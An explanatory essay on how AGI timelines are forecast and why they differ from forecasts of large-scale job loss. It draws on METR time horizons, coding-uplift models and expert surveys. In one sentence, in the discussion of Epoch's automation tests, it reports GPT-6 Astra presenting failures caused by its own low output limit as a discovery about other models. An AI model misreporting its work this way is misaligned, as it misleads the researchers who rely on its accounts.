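# AGI Timelines and the Problem of Forecasting Large-Scale Job Loss

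## Why the arrival of AGI and the loss of jobs are separate dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Employers can cut jobs with systems that fall well short of AGI, and an AI system can match a skilled person years before any employer uses it to replace that person. Researchers, companies and forecasters have published many estimates of when AGI will arrive, and readers often mistake these for estimates of when mass unemployment will begin.

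In September 2026, the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return, and that helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). That was slightly lower than in August, before Astra came out. Three months is far too short to test what Astra will do to employment, but anyone who accepts Brockman's view must also accept that AGI can exist while 96% of the labour force is in work.

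Part of the disagreement about AGI is over what the term means. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, but added that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A system could therefore meet his definition and still be unable to replace a typical employee.

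Some forecasters ask instead about transformative AI, meaning AI of any design that affects the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Unlike AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, transformative AI is defined by its actual effects on the world. AGI that nobody used would therefore not be transformative, while a large collection of narrower systems might be.

### From a capable system to a person without work

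For AGI to put people out of work, a capable system must exist, firms must adopt it, they must then need fewer workers, and the displaced workers must fail to find other work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, draw a similar distinction from economic history, in which technical capability, commercial scale and labour-market adjustment were separate stages. With electrification, for instance, firms had to redesign their layouts and production processes around the new motors. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), the outcome also depends on public policy. Policy can affect any of the four steps.

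Even the first step is harder to pin down than test scores suggest. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a discovery about the models under test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six newer models in a later round met the employee standard. These tasks come from one small research organisation, and models may do better in more routine offices. But if a model completes only two-thirds of a task, a person is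 still needed to find and fix the rest, so that person's job remains.

At the third step, a firm that needs less labour for each unit of output does not always need less labour in total. Suppose AI halves the hours a translation agency spends on each translation. If the price falls and customers order twice as many translations, the agency needs as many hours as before. If they order only a fifth more, it needs 40% fewer. The technology is the same in both cases, so a forecaster could not work out which to expect by measuring the AI system.

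Jobs can also be lost before AGI arrives. Epoch dropped the making of basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If ten people in an office each spend a tenth of their time on such charts and a machine takes over all of them, nine people can do the remaining work, so the office can cut one job without anything resembling AGI. Such cuts may already be under way. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, though he doubts that AI alone explains them. Even if it did, they would amount to little more than 0.1% of US employment over about three and a half years.

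AI researchers, too, seem to think of capability and job loss as separate events. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent in a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2079. The size of that gap is not very reliable, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and the two answers are therefore hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours suspects that respondents either expected people to keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or had not thought the questions through.

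### What counts as a lost job

Displacement occurs when a machine does work that a person was employed to do or would otherwise have been hired to do. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When an AI worker cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounted for 5.0 of every 12.2 jobs that people lost. When AI cost the same as a person, employers dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because they hired fewer people. Unemployment rose less with cheaper AI because firms expanded, which offset some of the losses. The results are little guide to the size of any real effect because they come from a simulation, but they show that displacement could be severe even if nobody were laid off.

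Gross job loss is the number of jobs that disappear. Net job loss is that number minus the jobs that appear over the same period, so it can be small or even negative when gross loss is large. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, give figures for the United States between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread. Existing firms lost almost a million jobs a year on balance, while new firms added 2.78 million a year, so total employment grew by about 1.8 million a year. Data on existing firms alone would have shown a long decline. New jobs also tend to enter the statistics later than losses, so early figures can exaggerate net job loss.

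Even if AI causes only a small net change in employment, people who lose their jobs may be unable to do the new ones. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects AI to cause significant gross disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for the workers affected, even if its net effect on employment is small. He is also reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. These views are compatible, but much of the public argument about AI and jobs treats gross and net forecasts as though only one could be right.

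Unemployment is another separate quantity. In the United States, people count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find it in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count even if they haven't searched. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force that is unemployed, where the labour force is everyone employed or unemployed. The labour force participation rate is the labour force as a percentage of the adult civilian population outside institutions such as prisons. An unemployed person who stops looking for work therefore leaves the labour force and no longer counts in the unemployment rate.

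Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) supplies the numbers for a small experiment. In October the labour force was 170.7 million and 7.1 million of those people were unemployed, a rate of 4.1%. Let one million more people lose their jobs:

| What the million people do | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All look for new work | rises from 4.1% to 4.7% | stays at 61.9% |
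| All stop looking | rises from 4.1% to 4.2% | falls to about 61.6% |

Employment falls by a million in both rows. The second row is plausible, since 6.0 million Americans outside the labour force said in October that they wanted a job, and part of November's fall in unemployment came from people leaving the labour force. Employment figures also include anyone who did any paid work during the survey week, so a designer whose clients have cut her from five days to one still counts as employed. A low unemployment rate is therefore good evidence that AI has not left many people searching for work, but weaker evidence that it has displaced few.

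### Reading a forecast made of probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will be reached. Useful timelines give a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible date, instead of naming a single year. For example, a forecaster might assign a 10% chance to AGI arriving before 2029, 40% to 2029 through 2033, 40% to 2034 through 2049, and 10% to 2050 or later, including never. Her median is the end of 2033, because half the probability falls before that point and half after. Her 80% interval, which covers the middle 80% of the probability, runs from 2029 through 2049.

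If AGI came in 2052, that would not prove the forecaster wrong, because she gave a one-in-ten chance to its arriving that late. Over many forecasts, the truth should fall outside a good forecaster's 80% intervals one time in five. Her median is also not her single most likely year. She put eight counters on each year from 2029 to 2033 and only two and a half on each year of the period after that, so her distribution has a near-term hump and a long tail. Real forecasts often have this shape. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, using a four-part definition that includes robotic skills. Reporting that as "AGI by 2033" leaves out the 50% chance that AGI comes later or not at all.

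The date of large-scale job loss depends on two uncertain quantities, the date of AGI and the lag before it affects employment. Suppose the 80% interval for AGI runs from 2030 to 2040, and the 80% interval for the lag runs from 5 to 15 years. If the two quantities are independent and both have bell-shaped distributions, the date of job loss centres on 2045, with a margin of about 7 years on either side (the square root of 5² + 5²). The margin is less than the 10 years that simple addition would give because an unusually late AGI and an unusually long lag seldom coincide. The 80% interval for job loss therefore runs from 2038 to 2052, a width of 14 years, compared with 10 years for each of the two quantities.

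The assumption of independence is open to question. For an AGI date A and a lag L, the general rule is

Var(A + L) = Var(A) + Var(L) + 2 Cov(A, L),

where the variance, Var, measures spread and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two move together. If AGI comes late, firms will have had years of practice with weaker systems and the lag may be short, which makes the last term negative. In the example, a correlation of −0.5 would bring the interval back to 10 years, and only a stronger link than that would make the job date more certain than the AGI date. An investment slump that delayed both research and adoption would work in the opposite direction and widen the interval, to 20 years at the extreme. The lag can also be negative, if heavy job losses begin before AGI.

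The discussion so far assumes that large-scale job loss will happen and considers only when. To estimate the chance that it happens by a given year, a forecaster has to include both the case where AGI has arrived by then and the case where it has not. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, a 30% chance of large-scale job loss by then if AGI has arrived, and a 10% chance if it has not. The total chance of large-scale job loss by 2035 is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 20%. These inputs are invented, but the same calculation works with other estimates, and it shows how someone can think AGI is as likely as not by 2035 and still think large-scale job loss by then is unlikely.

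### How many jobs, and over how long

Large-scale displacement means displacement big enough to move national employment figures. A forecast of it is useful only if it specifies a percentage of the workforce and a period. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, which one of the bank's economists put in June at 15 million people over a decade. That is about 1.5 million people a year in an economy that employs 164 million. If the same displacement happened over two years, it would be more than 7 million a year, which is more than the total number of people unemployed in the United States in October 2026.

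The speed of adoption can affect how many displaced workers leave the labour force for good, as well as how many are displaced each year. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modelled two economies in which AI eventually displaces the same number of workers. Adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. At its peak, the slow transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year; the same formula gives nearly 9% for the fast one. Displaced workers must retrain, and the retraining system can take only a limited number at a time. When they arrive faster, the queue lengthens, wages dip in the sectors that take them in, and more of them give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good, and so are not counted in the unemployment rate, rises from 8% to 26%. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to produce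 the 8%, so only the increase is a result, and its size depends on the retraining capacity one assumes.

Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms respond to lower costs by expanding and hiring again, but expansion takes time. A sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of one percent. Neither model measures the real economy, and the settings of both are open to dispute. Still, it is significant that speed causes much of the harm in both, even though the bottleneck is retraining in one and the growth of firms in the other.

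Berger's definition of persistent mass unemployment specifies both scale and duration, as a forecast needs to: "something on the scale of 2009-13 or worse", and for longer. A claim precise enough to check might give a 30% chance that AI will displace at least 9% of American workers, in gross terms, within some five-year period before 2040. The five-year limit matters because an average over a longer period can hide a short period of heavy losses. If 9% of workers were displaced over ten years, for example, most of the losses could fall in just two of them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and machines, describes one case in which machines replace workers gradually and another in which machine-only firms abruptly drive out those that employ people, and it allows for the first to come before the second.

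## How forecasters calculate a date for AGI

Many published dates for AGI come from extrapolating a trend. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI capability, fits a curve to its past growth, decides what level would count as AGI, and finds the date when the curve reaches that level. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the time remaining is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes. Past data give at least a rough growth rate but are little help in choosing the required level, because there is no agreed example of AGI to measure.

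### METR's time horizon

The most widely shared trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve for each system, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

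P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(log h − log t)])

Here t is the length of the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because at t = h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the probability is 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, which the system usually finishes several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the right comparison is with a capable newcomer, such as a new hire, because staff who already know a project work faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work because each is self-contained and a program can score the answer.

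METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Four hundred days later, the horizon would be 21, 42 or 113 hours, depending on which doubling time is used.

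Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run growth rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the next record, by Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

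*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November after METR had added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's range.

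Suppose that AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times the present level, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AGI would arrive in 20 months, in the summer of 2028. If AGI requires ten working years instead, the date moves to the summer of 2029, and no measurement can settle which requirement is right.

Errors in the human times matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in November, found that these errors could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a more serious problem. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI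 systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in the years when models moved through the easier range may therefore be a poor guide to later growth.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times lower on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a far bigger shortfall inside companies, with the extrapolated METR trend at 80% success reaching 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from other test scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a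 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a year and a half of progress. Work that needs judgement fits the trend worst. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, so a forecaster can follow progress for longer than any one test allows. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. At 15 points a year, the frontier would not have reached 174 until the middle of 2027.

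ECI points don't correspond to any set amount of work, and nobody can say what score AGI would have. The two highest-scoring models were among the six that failed to meet Epoch's employee standard in Hong's tests. Forecasters therefore use the index mainly to link other quantities. The AI Futures Project ties it to effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted upward for better methods. In its model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Forecasters can then ask how a more meaningful quantity, such as programmers' speed or an AI company's revenue, changes as the index rises.

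### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone on the way to AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated its arrival mainly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

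An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Their simplest model therefore tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles every d months. If uplift today is u, then after t months it is

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Setting this equal to U, the uplift at the milestone, and solving for t gives the wait in months:

t = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, chose median values of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings of five months each, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, the calculation gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

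| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| d = 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| u = 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| u = 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| u = 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| U = 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The calculated wait depends much more on d than on U. Doubling the required uplift U from 20 to 40 adds only five months, while doubling d from 5 to 10 doubles the wait. The wait is also sensitive to u when u is close to 1, because u − 1 is then so small that a slight error in u changes it severalfold.

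Estimates of u vary widely. A METR study from February 2026 found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research and development labour, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a compromise between these. Using the highest value instead of the lowest moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder by more than two and a half years.

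The estimate of d also rests on surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the later one a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. The later survey also concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

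Experiments could eventually replace the surveys. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6 on a single task. Calculating u would also require knowing how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI.

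The formula also has a conceptual problem. Uplift measures how much AI speeds up engineers, whereas an Automated Coder must work without them. A reader of the August post objected that no speed-up shows that AI can do the job alone. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If people must still do more than a twentieth of the work at their old speed, uplift can never reach 20, however fast AI does the rest. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. If AI remains unable to do some tasks, the curve flattens before it reaches 20 and the formula gives a date that is much too early.

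The group's full model replaces the fixed doubling time with a simulation. As AI takes over more coding tasks, research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster and uplift doubles more quickly. Changes in the supply of chips and researchers also raise or lower the growth rate. The simulation calculates the required uplift, which is 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple formula because the simulation leaves out the fact that AI can do some coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

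### Time horizon and revenue as alternative anchors

The same simulation can define an Automated Coder by time horizon or by revenue. If it uses time horizon, the forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could replace a company's engineers, and the model calculates the effective compute needed to reach it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group concedes that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or start doubling faster.

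With the revenue anchor, the forecaster extrapolates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, so the forecasters assumed slower growth of five to seven times a year. They then had to guess a company's revenue when it first had an Automated Coder. If one forecaster's guess is ten times another's, their dates are 15 months apart at sixfold annual growth. The required level is easier to set for uplift because it follows more directly from the definition of the milestone.

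All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became slightly more confident as a result. How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods could have gone wrong separately. If three estimates each have a standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √[(1 + 2ρ)/3].

Averaging three equally uncertain estimates reduces the uncertainty by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 7% if the correlation is 0.8. The correlation here is probably well above zero, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, and an error in it moves every date in the same direction. One person also chose the inputs for all three, and someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may find inputs that produce that date the most natural. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured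 their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing values, although Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

The three authors' own forecasts, which adjust the model's output for whatever they think it leaves out, were much further apart than the three methods. As of August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

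| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's because he expected it to contain unknown errors and thought training data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

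### From an Automated Coder to AGI

The AI Futures Project's version of AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than matching skilled people. To estimate when TED-AI will arrive, the project takes the date it forecasts for the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace programmers, and adds the time AI-assisted research would take to get from there to TED-AI.

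Besides coding, that research requires computing power for experiments and skill in choosing which ones are worth running, which the group calls research taste. A better method is also of no use until a company has trained a model with it. The August version of the forecasting model was the first to include this training time, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Halstead then adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the two milestones to allow for unforeseen delays. He also put random upper limits on the gap because AI could speed up chip design and production, an effect the model does not include.

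All these dates apply only if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They don't account for the chance that governments or companies will deliberately slow it down. A reader who expects a pause or strict regulation would therefore place both milestones later than these dates.

### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Anthropic's internal capability index rose about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate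 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Such an AI could presumably replace the software engineers as well.

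The forecasters tried several simple extrapolations for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A straight-line projection of research taste and a projection of how much research Anthropic has automated both gave dates in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift, the method most similar to the summer's formula, gave mid-2028. They also went back to the August model, kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by the amount METR's report implies, and got a median of February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others because such simulations were rare and the forecasters had reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

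The forecast date depends a good deal on whether AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

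Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two objections. First, METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely one. If so, AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed, and the feedback is weaker. Second, METR studied only research at an AI company. TED-AI must also match the best experts in every other field, and some of those fields may yield training data slowly however good the AI researcher is. METR's report contains no evidence about that, so anyone who, before November, expected a long delay between a superhuman AI researcher and AGI has no reason from the report to expect a shorter one now.

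## How far AGI dates can be trusted

The AI Futures Project expects AGI much sooner than most surveyed experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 330 members from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments.

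### What the LEAP panel expects

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

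In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it came, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption:

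| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' median without the condition is therefore about 2057, not 2050. This figure is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. It is also unclear which standard for AGI the members had in mind. A footnote to the results describes AGI as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

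In the same survey, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture. This is well above the 20% chance they gave for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference arises because the 35% figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. But some experts may also expect AI to transform society without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

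### Why the AI Futures dates are so much earlier

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts in April 2026, the month the LEAP survey began. For TED-AI, its version of AGI, Kokotajlo's median was about mid-2029 and Lifland's about mid-2033. The LEAP median is about 24 years later than Lifland's.

The definitions explain little of this gap. TED-AI requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, so on skill alone LEAP's should arrive first. LEAP's cost limit would delay its AGI, but probably by only a few years. If the first system with the necessary skill cost 100 times as much as the workers it matches, and its price fell by two-thirds each year, it would meet the limit in under three years. LEAP also requires a majority of its panel to agree that AGI exists, and people could argue about that for some time. The AI Futures dates leave out deliberate slowdowns, which LEAP members were free to consider,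 but a slowdown would have to last for decades to account for the whole gap.

The two groups also use different methods. The AI Futures Project extends recent trends and assumes that AI will speed up AI research. LEAP members can use any method, and some start from much older history. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He started from the fact that the problems were about 100 years old on average and mathematicians had solved only one, then allowed for the speed of AI progress. Starting from a century of slow progress will usually give a later date than starting from the past two years.

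The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. 80,000 Hours compared three groups that all used Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI. In 2022, superforecasters in a tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave the same chance by about 2029. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2027. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 explains some of the difference between the first group and the others, but people who follow AI closely also tend to be those who already expect a lot from it.

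In 2021 Lifland's median forecast was 2060, partly because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates. By mid-2024 it was 2035, and he attributes at least part of the last revision to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He may have learned from their arguments or simply absorbed their views, and even he would find it hard to tell which.

LEAP's members also disagree with one another. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a test of hard programming problems by 2030, a score nearly twice the median expert's forecast. When the median forecast for AGI is 2050, some experts may still expect it much sooner.

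### How wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2116, so the change in wording moved the date by 69 years.

The answers were also inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These estimates cannot both be right, because an AI that can do every task can do an AI researcher's job. Respondents may have pictured simple tasks when they read the first question and a colleague when they read the second.

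LEAP has had a problem with wording too. Its first survey, in summer 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which scenario would best match reality. A critic objected that even the slow scenario was demanding. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less had no suitable option, and calling an ambitious scenario "slow" might make respondents think rapid progress was normal.

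A LEAP author, speaking personally, replied that members only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario covered anything slower. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some members had even said AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a reasonable defence of using three scenarios, but the descriptions may still have influenced the answers.

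A second objection led to a correction. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The institute had reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert certain that 23% of colleagues would vote for the rapid scenario would think it had almost no chance of winning the vote. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, now carries a note on the corrected wording. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree.

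### Dates from company leaders

The earliest dates usually come from the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030".

Predicting an early date for AGI helps an AI company attract investors and staff, and people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to lead such a company. But these leaders also see unreleased models. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and expects progress to run perhaps a few years behind their dates.

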